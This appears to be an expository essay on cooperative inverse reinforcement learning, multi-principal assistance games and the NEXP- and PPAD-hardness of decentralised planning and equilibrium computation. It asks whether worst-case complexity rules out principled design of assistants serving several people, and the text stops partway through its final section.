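# Whether worst-case game complexity matters for designing assistants that serve several people

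## Serving several people as a game, and what makes a game hard to compute

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing beforehand what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and called it CIRL. The two players are a human and an assistant. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state once both have acted, a reward function with a parameter θ, a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The starting state and θ are drawn from the prior, which both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on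 the state, the two actions and θ.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a person and a kitchen robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The dish the person wants, θ, is either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both players score 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise. The person cannot tell the robot which dish it is, so the robot has to infer it from the ingredients the person prepares.

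Because both players share the same reward, the human has a reason to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human first makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that infers from two staples that the human prefers staples will then make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each may lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50, so the human could gain about 4 by giving up 0.02 at the start.

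### Several principals

In a multi-principal assistance game (MPAG), an assistant acts on behalf of several people, called principals. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), the later of two papers with that main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give each principal a private reward function and have the assistant maximise welfare, an aggregate of all the principals' rewards. By default welfare is the sum of those rewards, though an egalitarian designer might use the reward of the worst-off principal instead. A principal's type is what they privately know about their own preferences, and it stays fixed during the game.

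An assistant serving one person has the same objective as that person. With several people, the assistant maximises welfare while each person maximises their own reward, and these objectives differ once people's preferences do. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and a person may gain by misreporting their preferences.

An assistant orders one dinner for two housemates, Ana and Ben. Ana's rewards for curry, pizza and sushi are (0.6, 0.4, 0), and Ben's are (0, 0.4, 0.6). Pizza is nobody's favourite, but it gives the pair a total of 0.8, while curry and sushi each give 0.6. If the rewards were instead (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), pizza would total 0.2, and curry and sushi would each total 0.9. Each person's favourite is the same in both cases, so an assistant that learns only favourites has no rule that picks the best dish in both.

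The earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), contains a general version of this point. It studies an assistant that watches people choose among options for a while and then commits to one option, with each person's rewards summing to 1, as Ana's and Ben's do. The assistant loses nothing if there is a single person who always chooses their best option, but if there are several people, some sets of rewards make its shortfall against the best option grow in proportion to the length of play.

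Asking for the numbers themselves raises the other difficulty, because each housemate can gain by exaggerating. Suppose each reports three numbers that sum to 1, and the assistant orders the dish with the highest total, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If both are honest, they eat pizza and get 0.4 each. If Ana reports 1 for curry and 0 for the rest while Ben stays honest, curry's total is 1, against 0.4 for pizza and 0.6 for sushi, so Ana gets 0.6 and Ben gets nothing. If Ben also exaggerates, by reporting 1 for sushi, curry and sushi tie and each housemate expects 0.3. If Ben exaggerates and Ana stays honest, the assistant orders sushi and Ana gets nothing. Each housemate therefore does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but when both exaggerate they expect 0.3 each instead of the 0.4 they would get if both were honest.

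The assistant's rule for choosing dinners based on people's reports is a mechanism, meaning any rule, fixed in advance, that turns people's reports or behaviour into an outcome. Some mechanisms resist misreporting better than others, within limits set by a theorem of Allan Gibbard's in voting theory.

### The family of models

Assistance games belong to a family of models that differ in how many agents make decisions, what each can see, and whose reward counts. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the whole family on examples small enough to compute by hand.

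The simplest of these models is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent sees the whole state. For example, an agent might move along a corridor of three cells, where each step succeeds 80% of the time and reaching the right-hand end earns a reward. The agent needs to know only its current cell, so it can use a stationary policy, which is one whose choice depends only on the current state. The best such policy here is to always move right.

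A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also has one agent, but the agent cannot see the whole state. Garrido-Merchán's example is a sensor that reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, one reading of "left" raises its belief that the object is in the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The agent can replace its entire history of readings with this belief, a probability for each state, without losing any useful information.

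A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) extends a POMDP to several agents who share one reward but have separate private observations. Suppose two rescuers know that a victim is behind one of two doors, and each gets a private signal that is right eight times in ten. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, lose 10 if both enter the other, and incur a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, each should follow their own signal, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, they do best by ignoring the signals and agreeing on a door in advance, for an expected score of 0. A planner who saw both signals would have an expected score of 6 with either penalty. The problem is harder than a POMDP because a belief about the world is no longer enough. Each rescuer also has to predict the other's choice, which depends on a signal they haven't seen.

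A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a Dec-POMDP in which each agent has its own reward, so there may be no joint plan that is best for everyone.

The one-human assistance game is a Dec-POMDP whose private information is unusually simple, because only the human has any and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP whose single agent is an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator gives the human a prescription, a function that specifies an action for each type the human might have ("bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup"). An MPAG is still a Dec-POMDP if its principals all work for the common welfare, but it becomes a POSG if each pursues their own reward.

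The move to a POSG also changes what counts as a solution. The solution to an MDP, a POMDP or a Dec-POMDP is a policy, or a set of policies, that maximises a single quantity. When rewards differ, the usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, such as the two exaggerated dinner reports, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

A correlated equilibrium lets the players share a source of chance. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the bathroom at seven, and the assistant tosses a coin and tells one of them to go and the other to wait. If Ben hears "wait", he gains nothing by going anyway, since he knows that Ana has heard "go". Formally, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions such that, when somebody draws from it and tells each player their own part, no player gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker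 condition, because players must decide whether to follow the recommendation before they see it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one, so each relaxation allows more solutions.

### Worst-case complexity

Complexity theory measures how the work of solving a problem grows with the length of its description, called the input size. For a game, the description is the full list of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. This list can be enormous when there are many players. If each player has five actions, two players have 25 joint actions and ten players have 9,765,625.

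An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, and theorists generally call such algorithms "efficient". The analysis is worst-case because the bound has to hold for every input of a given size, including inputs that never occur in practice. A hardness proof therefore applies to a class of inputs as a whole, and an algorithm may still be fast on most of them.

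The main tool for proving hardness is the reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B quickly translates any instance of A into an instance of B whose solution gives a solution to the original. If every problem in a class reduces to B, then B is hard for that class, since a fast algorithm for B would solve them all quickly. If B also belongs to the class, it is complete for that class.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the standard example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems reduce to this one, and it reduces to them, so a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for all. *Rumors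 swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to illustrate the same contrast, and reports that most computer scientists believe finding a solution really is harder than checking one. Five complexity classes matter for games.

| Class | What membership means | A problem to picture | Do its hardest members lack a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
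| P | A polynomial-time algorithm finds the answer | The shortest route between two stations | No, every member has one |
| NP | A polynomial-time algorithm checks a proposed solution | Completing a Sudoku on an ever larger grid | Believed, not proved |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long it takes | Whether the player to move can force a win at Hex on a board of any size | Believed, not proved |
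| NEXP | Checking a proposed solution may take exponential time | Three-colouring a network so vast that only a short program can list its links | Proved |
| PPAD | A solution always exists, is quick to check, and corresponds to an end of some path | Given one end of a path in a vast network of separate paths, finding any other end, on that path or another | Believed, not proved |

The step from PSPACE to NEXP is easiest to see in the planning models. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has about a million possible histories of length ten. A POMDP planner can work through these histories one at a time and reuse the memory. In a Dec-POMDP, the planner has to fix in advance what each agent will do after every history, because the agents can't pool their observations later. It must therefore choose a function from histories to actions for each agent, and by Garrido-Merchán's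 count, the number of such functions for one agent over ten steps has more than 105,000 digits.

The last column of the table affects how far a hardness result can be relied on. NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Hardness for NP, PSPACE or PPAD rests on conjecture, and conjectures in this area are sometimes refuted. The exponential-time hypothesis of 1999 held that deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables has a solution takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The algorithm is still very far from polynomial, and whether P equals NP remains open. Fortnow also points out that the answer might matter less in practice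 than people expect. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing solvers still work well for the problems people care about.

### Searching for something that must exist

PPAD needs a separate explanation because finding a Nash equilibrium does not fit the usual pattern of NP-hardness. A Sudoku grid may have no solution, and deciding whether it has one is already hard. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the only difficulty is finding one.

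*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains why this makes NP-completeness very unlikely. Suppose one could translate any logical formula into a game so that every equilibrium of the game showed whether the formula has a solution. Then, for a formula with no solution, any equilibrium of its game would be a short proof that none exists. Hardly any theorist expects every unsolvable formula to have such a proof. The argument requires that an equilibrium be quick to check as well as certain to exist. In a two-player game, one can check a proposed equilibrium quickly by working out whether either player could earn more with a different action against the other's strategy. By contrast, a shortest tour through a list of cities must also exist, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest.

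PPAD is defined by a puzzle called End-of-Line, which *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) describes using two small circuits. The puzzle is set in a network of 2^*n* nodes, each with at most one arrow coming in and one going out. One circuit computes the node after any given node, and the other computes the node before it. The starting node has an arrow out and none in. Its path must stop somewhere, so the network has at least one other end, and the task is to find one. Following the arrows always works, but the path may be exponentially long. PPAD contains every search problem with quickly checkable solutions that reduces to this puzzle.

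*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) lists approximate Nash equilibria and approximate market equilibria among the PPAD-complete problems, and calls PPAD-hardness "strong evidence" of intractability. It falls short of proof because every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P equaled NP. NEXP-hard problems would have none even then.

### Three computational jobs

People use "solving the game" to mean at least three different tasks, and a proof about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

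One task is to find any equilibrium. This is the search problem that PPAD describes. In the dinner game, an equilibrium is easy to find. Both housemates exaggerate, and their expected total is 0.6.

Another is to find an equilibrium with good welfare. The difference in welfare between the best equilibrium and just any equilibrium can be arbitrarily large, even when nobody's interests conflict. Garrido-Merchán proves this with a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. They each score *K* if both choose 1, score nothing if both choose 0, and lose *P* if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses *P*. This is true however large *K* is, so an algorithm guaranteed only to find some equilibrium may return that one.

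The designer still has to choose the assistant's own rule. People respond to the rule once it is fixed, so the designer partly determines the game they play. Suppose Ana and Ben's assistant stops adding up reports. Instead, it asks each of them for one favourite dish, orders that dish if they agree, and orders pizza if they don't. Ana gains nothing by naming pizza, since pizza arrives anyway, and she would lose by naming sushi. Ben's position mirrors hers, so both answer honestly and the total reward is 0.8. Finding this rule took almost no equilibrium computation. But the rule does poorly with the other pair of rewards, where honest answers would bring a pizza worth 0.2. How good a rule is depends on which types are likely and how people will behave under it, so searching for the best rule means predicting behaviour under every candidate.

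That search can be easier or harder than finding an equilibrium. In an explicitly listed two-player game, a player who can publicly commit to a strategy can compute the best commitment in polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-hard when the other player may have one of several types. An assistant faces this uncertainty because its principals have types it does not know.

A designer has to produce a rule for the assistant to follow, whereas the best-known hardness proofs concern equilibria and optimal joint plans, across whole classes of games and on their worst inputs. A good design might avoid this hardness in three ways. The situations that real assistants face may have structure that the worst inputs lack, trained policies may do well without reaching an exact equilibrium, and designers may be free to pick solution concepts or mechanisms that are easy to compute. The question is whether,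 given these possibilities, worst-case hardness rules out a principled design for an assistant that serves several people.

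## What the hardness proofs establish

### Agents who cannot compare notes

The strongest lower bound in this area concerns Dec-POMDPs, where several agents share one reward but see different things. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least *K* over *T* steps. This holds for two agents and for any larger fixed number. They assume that *T* is smaller than the number of states and that each probability and reward takes a constant number of bits. The limit on *T* keeps the problem inside NEXP, since a policy for a vastly longer game might be too long to write down even in exponential time.

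The proof starts from a tiling problem. The input is a list of tile types, rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other, a tile type required in the top left corner, and the width *n* of a square grid. The question is whether tiles can fill the grid while meeting these requirements. The input gives *n* in binary, so a short description can specify a very large grid. A grid of width 1,024 has more than a million squares, and adding ten binary digits to the width multiplies that number by about a million.

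Bernstein and colleagues turn the grid into a test for two agents who cannot communicate. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the environment checks the answers. Agents who saw the same square must have named the same tile, agents who saw neighbouring squares must have named tiles that are allowed to be neighbours, and the corner must get its required tile. The agents score 0 if they pass and −1 if they fail.

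If the grid has a valid tiling, the agents can agree on it beforehand and never fail. Conversely, agents who never fail must be using a valid tiling, because the same-square check forces both to use the same tiling and the neighbour checks can test any adjacent pair. The best expected reward is therefore 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists.

The reduction works only if the game stays small while the grid is huge, so the environment reveals the squares one binary digit at a time. This takes 40 steps for a grid 1,024 squares wide. The state of the game holds only the latest digit, a count of the digits so far, and a running record of whether the two squares could still be equal, adjacent or in the corner. The agents must remember the positions themselves, and a policy is a table from remembered positions to tiles, as large as the grid. The game would be trivial for a single planner who saw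 both squares, because it could look up a permitted pair of tiles each time, whether or not the answers fitted into one overall tiling.

The bound needs no unproved assumption because P is known to be strictly smaller than NEXP. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, and NEXP contains all problems solvable in exponential time. A polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would make every problem in NEXP solvable in polynomial time, which is impossible. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the worst case to take doubly exponential time, but this is a conjecture.

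A designer wants a policy rather than a yes or no answer. Writing the policy out as a full table would take exponential time, and the tiling games also rule out an efficient algorithm that returns an optimal policy as a short, fast program. Given such an algorithm, anyone could prove that a grid has no tiling by running the algorithm and pointing to a pair of squares on which the program it returns fails. Every problem in NEXP would then have short, quickly checkable proofs of its "no" answers, which would also contradict the hierarchy theorems.

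Accounts of this result differ on how many agents are needed for NEXP-completeness in a special case called the Dec-MDP, where the agents' combined observations always reveal the whole state. The text that Bernstein and colleagues put online in 2013 is a conference paper from 2000, and it proves NEXP-completeness for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents. The proof adds a third agent that sees everything but has only one available action, so it cannot affect the outcome. For two-agent Dec-MDPs, the paper establishes only PSPACE-hardness. The 2002 journal version, with Robert Givan as a further author, proves NEXP-completeness for these too, so two agents are enough in both the general model and the special case.

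In the original tiling reduction, a policy can fail on some pairs of squares and still be nearly optimal. On the grid 1,024 squares wide, each pair comes up about once in 1.1 trillion games, so agents that fail on only one pair lose almost nothing on average. Raising the penalty for failure from 1 to *n*⁴ makes such failures matter, provided the rewards may have a few more digits. Every policy for a grid with no tiling then loses at least 1 on average, and estimating the best achievable reward to within 0.4 is as hard as computing it exactly. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that finding a joint policy within a fixed error of the best is NEXP-hard. But an error of 0.4 is tiny compared with a penalty of *n*⁴, so the scaled tiling game does not rule out an algorithm that always comes within, say, 1% of the full range of rewards.

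Conflict between agents makes the problem harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in 2007 that when two teams compete in a POSG, deciding whether one of them has a strategy with positive expected reward is NEXP^NP-complete. NEXP^NP is the class of problems that a NEXP computation could solve if it could also call a solver for NP problems.

### Equilibria as networks of gates

For players with different rewards, the central theorem is that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete. In a matrix game, the players play once, and a table lists their payoffs. The proof translates the End-of-Line puzzle into a network of gates, and the network into a game.

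*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) bases a hardness proof on the threshold game, in which each node of a network acts as a simple gate. Each node holds a number between 0 and 1. If the numbers feeding into a node add up to clearly more than a half, the node must be close to 0, and if they add up to clearly less than a half, it must be close to 1. If the sum is near a half, the node can take any value. Suppose three nodes are connected in a ring. If the first is high, the second must be low, the third high and the first low, which is a contradiction. Starting with a low value also leads to a contradiction, so all three nodes must be near a half. Suitable values exist for every network, but finding them in a large network is PPAD-hard.

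The proof represents the numbers in the network as probabilities in mixed strategies. A player with two actions can choose the first with any probability from 0 to 1, and the payoffs can reward that player for doing the opposite of their neighbours. An equilibrium of a game with one player per node then gives a solution for the network. To reduce the game to two players, the proof has each of them pick a node and act on its behalf, and adds a side game that makes them spread their picks evenly over the nodes.

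This last step limits the accuracy that the theorem covers. With *n* nodes, the players put only about 1/*n* of their probability on each, so a fixed error in their payoffs could hide complete failure at many nodes. The PPAD-hardness of two-player games therefore applies to equilibria whose error shrinks as some inverse power of the game's size. Allowing a fixed error makes the problem easier, but it probably remains difficult.

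### Games without a last step

Assistants usually deal with people over time. A stochastic game models this as play that moves from state to state, with each player maximising a discounted sum of rewards. In the turn-based kind, only one player has a choice in any given state. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the hardness of matrix games does not obviously carry over to turn-based games, because a turn-based game with a single state is just one player picking a favourite action. They nevertheless proved, using games with many players, that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in turn-based games is PPAD-hard, even if each player controls a single state and has non-zero rewards in at most four. They also showed that the problem belongs to PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a matrix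 game.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves hardness with only two players. It also replaces Nash equilibrium with coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept that is easy to compute in a matrix game. This doesn't make the problem easier in a turn-based game, because only one player acts in each state. With no pair of actions to correlate, a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a stationary Nash equilibrium.

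Their theorems hold with a fixed discount factor and a fixed error, so the problem is hard even under a moderate discount, where rewards a few dozen steps away hardly count, and even when the answer does not need many decimal places. The hardness comes from requiring a stationary policy. If a turn-based game has a last step, a planner can start there and work backwards, which Jin and colleagues note takes polynomial time. With a stationary policy, there is no last step to start from, and the right choice in one state depends on the choices in the states that follow, which may lead back to the first. These circular conditions can simulate a network of gates.

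Turn-based games are much easier when two players' interests are exactly opposed, so conflicting rewards alone do not cause this hardness. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI published in October 2026, lists new quasi-polynomial-time algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Quasi-polynomial time, such as *n* raised to the power log *n*, is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential time.

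Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for two versions of equilibrium. In the stronger version, which they call a perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating, whichever state the game starts in. Finding one is PPAD-hard without further assumptions. The weaker version limits only the average gain over a random starting state, so a policy can qualify even if a player could gain a lot by deviating in a small fraction of states. Their proof that this version is also PPAD-hard depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

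### Allowing some gates to fail

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is about generalized circuits, which are networks of arithmetic and logical gates that may feed back into one another. The task is to find a value between 0 and 1 for every wire so that every gate's output is approximately correct. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) shows that this is PPAD-hard even if every gate may be off by any fixed amount below 0.1. Under the conjecture, the task remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may also fail completely.

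PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proofs. The PCP theorem of the early 1990s implies that, for some fixed fraction below one, it is NP-hard to distinguish logical formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which no assignment satisfies more than that fraction of the clauses. Such arguments rely on the contrast between inputs that have a solution and inputs that are far from having one. This contrast is missing in PPAD, where every input has a solution. A proof must instead show how to recover an end of a path in End-of-Line from any set of wire values that breaks only a few gates. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) was the first paper to use PCP techniques in a reduction between problems inside PPAD.

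OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, which Panageas and colleagues cite as *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*. The preprint was part of a release that *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) described as 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. "Quasilinear" means that translating an End-of-Line puzzle into a circuit lengthens its description by little more than a constant factor. A much larger expansion would still prove PPAD-hardness, but it would give weaker bounds on running time. For example, if End-of-Line takes about 2^*n* steps and the translation squares the length of the input, the resulting bound for a circuit of length *N* is only about 2^√*N* steps.

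The conjecture can hold only for small fractions of failed gates. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which some versions of the circuit problem have polynomial-time algorithms.

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture strengthens several results about sharing things among people. Panageas and colleagues study the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, which assigns *N* items to *N* people without real money. Suppose an assistant uses it to assign rooms to housemates. Each housemate gets one unit of artificial money and buys probabilities of getting each room, adding up to one. The assistant looks for prices at which every room is exactly sold out, then draws a lottery with the resulting probabilities. No housemate prefers another's chances to their own. If each housemate assigns at most two different values to the rooms, an exact algorithm finds the prices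 quickly. With three values, 0, *a* and 1 for any fixed *a* in between, the problem is PPAD-complete at an error proportional to 1/*N*. Assuming the conjecture, it remains hard at a small fixed error. That error must be below 1/*e*, about 0.37, which a polynomial-time algorithm already achieves.

Theorists have long regarded correlated equilibria as easier to compute than Nash equilibria. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ease depends on each player having a short list of strategies. The paper studies polytope games, in which a strategy is a point in a region bounded by linear inequalities. Each corner of the region is a pure strategy, and the number of corners can be exponential in the number of inequalities. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete.

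Anagnostides and colleagues generalise the fixed point of a function, a point that the function leaves where it is, to a fixed set. This is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the function's values at the points in the set. A correlated equilibrium of a suitable game gives a fixed set, much as a Nash equilibrium gives a fixed point. To recover a fixed point from a fixed set, they run slowed-down copies of the function side by side, each moving points a different fraction of the way to where the original function sends them. The same weights have to work for every copy, so at least one copy must contain an approximate fixed point.

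The theorem assumes the algorithm must list the equilibrium explicitly, using at most polynomially many combinations of strategies, and at an accuracy that is fine relative to the length of the list. The accuracy condition matters because an algorithm allowed to list on the order of 1/ε points can find a fixed set with error ε by applying the function repeatedly.

Hardness proofs also cover markets in which buyers have real budgets. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) proved the first intractability result for a market in which each buyer accepts a nearly optimal bundle of goods. They also linked this result to the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in both directions.

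Panageas and colleagues and Anagnostides and colleagues both assumed PCP-for-PPAD in their theorems, although OpenAI had already announced a proof of it. Anagnostides and colleagues wanted human experts to verify the proof first. The table shows what the results closest to an assistant's problem assume with and without that proof. Two of these results also depend on the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, the conjecture that End-of-Line takes time exponential in roughly *n*.

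| Problem | Accuracy covered | Assumed without OpenAI's proof | Assumed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium from a random starting state (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Fixed error | PCP-for-PPAD; PPAD is not in P | PPAD is not in P |
| Hylland–Zeckhauser prices with three levels of liking (Panageas and colleagues) | Fixed error | PCP-for-PPAD; PPAD is not in P | PPAD is not in P |
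| Correlated equilibrium in polytope games (Anagnostides and colleagues) | Error shrinking as an inverse power of the input size | PCP-for-PPAD; PPAD is not in P | PPAD is not in P |
| Nash equilibrium in two-player matrix games (Rubinstein) | Fixed error | Exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD | The same |
| Nash equilibrium, finer bounds (*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026)) | Approximate | PCP-for-PPAD; exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD | Exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD |

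Allowing a fixed error probably does not make two-player games easy to solve. The best known algorithm takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, where *n* is the number of actions per player, or around 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 actions. Rubinstein showed that no algorithm is much faster if the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD is true. That hypothesis is less safe to assume than it was in 2016 because OpenAI has refuted the original exponential-time hypothesis, although the refutation concerned logical formulas rather than End-of-Line, the problem that the PPAD version is about.

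All of these results depend on PPAD lying outside P, and proving that would also prove that P differs from NP. The day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Fortnow noted that none of them brings the P versus NP question closer to an answer. The claim that Nash equilibria are hard to compute therefore rests on a widely held belief, while the hardness of Dec-POMDPs has been proved outright.

### The pessimist's argument

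A pessimist about assistants for several people could put these theorems to work as follows.

1. An assistant that serves several people is principled only if it plays its part in an optimal joint policy, or in an equilibrium, of the game it is in with them.
2. That game belongs to a class for which finding such a policy is NEXP-hard or PPAD-hard.
3. So no efficient algorithm finds such a policy for the games that assistants face.
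4. So nobody can build a principled assistant for several people.

No published work appears to defend this argument in full, though several come close to parts of it. Bernstein and colleagues argue from hardness that the general problem has no efficient algorithm. They conclude, modestly, that researchers should stop looking for easy ways to turn decentralised problems into centralised ones and try something completely different. Daskalakis and colleagues extend the same inference to learning. Training is itself a computation, so if no efficient algorithm can compute a stationary equilibrium in the worst case, no efficient training method can learn one either. In the same paper, they also give an efficient learning algorithm for policies that may change with time.

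Aran Nayebi's 2025 complexity analysis of alignment among many agents comes closest to the pessimist's conclusion. Nayebi models alignment as a conversation in which multiple agents, including humans, must approximately agree on multiple objectives, and proves that with enough agents or enough objectives, the communication required becomes prohibitive, even for agents with unlimited computing power. This obstacle differs from NEXP- or PPAD-hardness because it concerns how much the parties must tell one another, and it would remain if P equalled NP. Nayebi also gives procedures that reach agreement, and recommends reducing or prioritising the objectives. The bound is not an obstacle for an assistant helping three housemates decide about dinner, because there are few agents and few objectives.

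The weakest inference is the one from premise 2 to premise 3. A hardness proof shows that every fast algorithm fails on some games in a class, but those games may all resemble the interrogation about tiles. The games that assistants face may have structure that puts them in a smaller, easier class, but only some kinds of structure make a problem easier. In the room-assignment markets that Panageas and colleagues construct, everyone uses the same three levels of liking, each person likes only a bounded number of rooms, and a bounded number of people like each room. These conditions sound realistic for a household or student dormitory, yet the problem remains PPAD-complete. It becomes easy when the three levels are cut to two. Each kind of structure has to be tested by proof or experiment, because intuition about which instances look natural is a poor guide to whether it helps.

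One answer to premise 1 is that trained policies need not be exact equilibria. A person is unlikely to care whether another policy would gain somebody a thousandth of a point. But for some games, the PPAD results limit how much allowing error helps. In turn-based stochastic games, finding a policy with a small fixed error, averaged over starting states, is still PPAD-hard if PCP-for-PPAD is true. Designers who rely on training must therefore either face easier games than the worst ones or accept errors larger than the constants in the proofs. Those constants can be very small, and most of the theorems prove only that a suitable constant exists. An assistant that each user could manipulate for a 5% gain might be acceptable in practice and outside the range of every theorem described here.

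The freedom to choose solution concepts and mechanisms counts against both premise 1 and premise 2. A designer need not use a stationary equilibrium, for example, when a policy that also depends on the time would serve people equally well. The designer also sets some of the game's rules. Ana and Ben's assistant orders pizza whenever they disagree, which makes honesty their best policy and requires no difficult computation. Designers still need to choose carefully, as the new results on correlated equilibria and Hylland–Zeckhauser prices show. Both are standard alternatives that a designer might choose for good reasons, but computing either becomes PPAD-hard under conditions that look harmless, such as a large strategy space or a third level of liking.

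Even if premise 3 were true, premise 4 would need further support. "Efficient" describes how running time grows as games get larger without limit, but an assistant for a particular family has to handle games of a particular size. An exponential algorithm can be fast enough for four people with six options but too slow for forty people whose conversations last a month.

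## Which hardness proofs apply to an assistant with several principals

The pessimist's second premise places the assistant's game in a class that contains very hard games, but every such class also contains easy ones. For example, a POSG in which each player has only one action is trivial to solve. To carry a hardness proof over to MPAGs, one has to show that an MPAG can simulate the games the proof constructs. This is simple for PPAD-hardness, but it appears to fail for NEXP-hardness unless people keep acquiring private information during the game.

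### Matrix games with an idle assistant

Any two-player matrix game can be written as a multi-principal assistance game (MPAG). Ana has one player's actions and payoffs, Ben has the other's, and the assistant's only action is to do nothing. Each principal has only one possible type, the world has one state, and play lasts one step. This qualifies as an MPAG because the assistant's only policy trivially maximises welfare, and its Nash equilibria are those of the matrix game. Finding an equilibrium of an MPAG is therefore PPAD-hard, because finding one of a two-player matrix game is.

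This embedding is derived from the published theorem on matrix games and is subject to the same condition on accuracy. Garrido-Merchán uses the same method for stochastic games, since a stochastic game with one state is a matrix game.

The embedding gives the assistant no decisions to make. The hard part is predicting how Ana and Ben will respond to each other. A planner can easily find the best outcome for the pair by adding the two payoffs in each cell of the table and picking the largest total. If Ana and Ben have 1,000 actions each, this takes only a million additions.

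Prediction matters more once the assistant has a real choice. Suppose it can either book a dinner worth 0.8 to the pair or leave them to plan the evening. Leaving them alone is better only if they would reach a total above 0.8. A designer who expects equilibrium play must compute an equilibrium to choose well. If there are several, the designer must also guess which one the pair will reach. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that even finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard.

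The same hardness makes it doubtful that people will reach an equilibrium in large games. If no efficient algorithm can find one, we have little reason to expect two housemates to. A designer can probably learn more from records of how people behave under a rule than from an equilibrium calculation. A designer can also keep the game small. If the assistant asks Ana and Ben to each pick a favourite dish out of three, there are only nine pairs of answers, few enough to check by hand.

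### One person and a coordinator

The NEXP proof depends on two agents who each learn things the other does not. In the tiling games of Bernstein and colleagues, each private bit doubles the number of squares an agent might have to choose a tile for. This construction does not work in a one-human assistance game, because the only private information is a single type, and the input lists every possible type.

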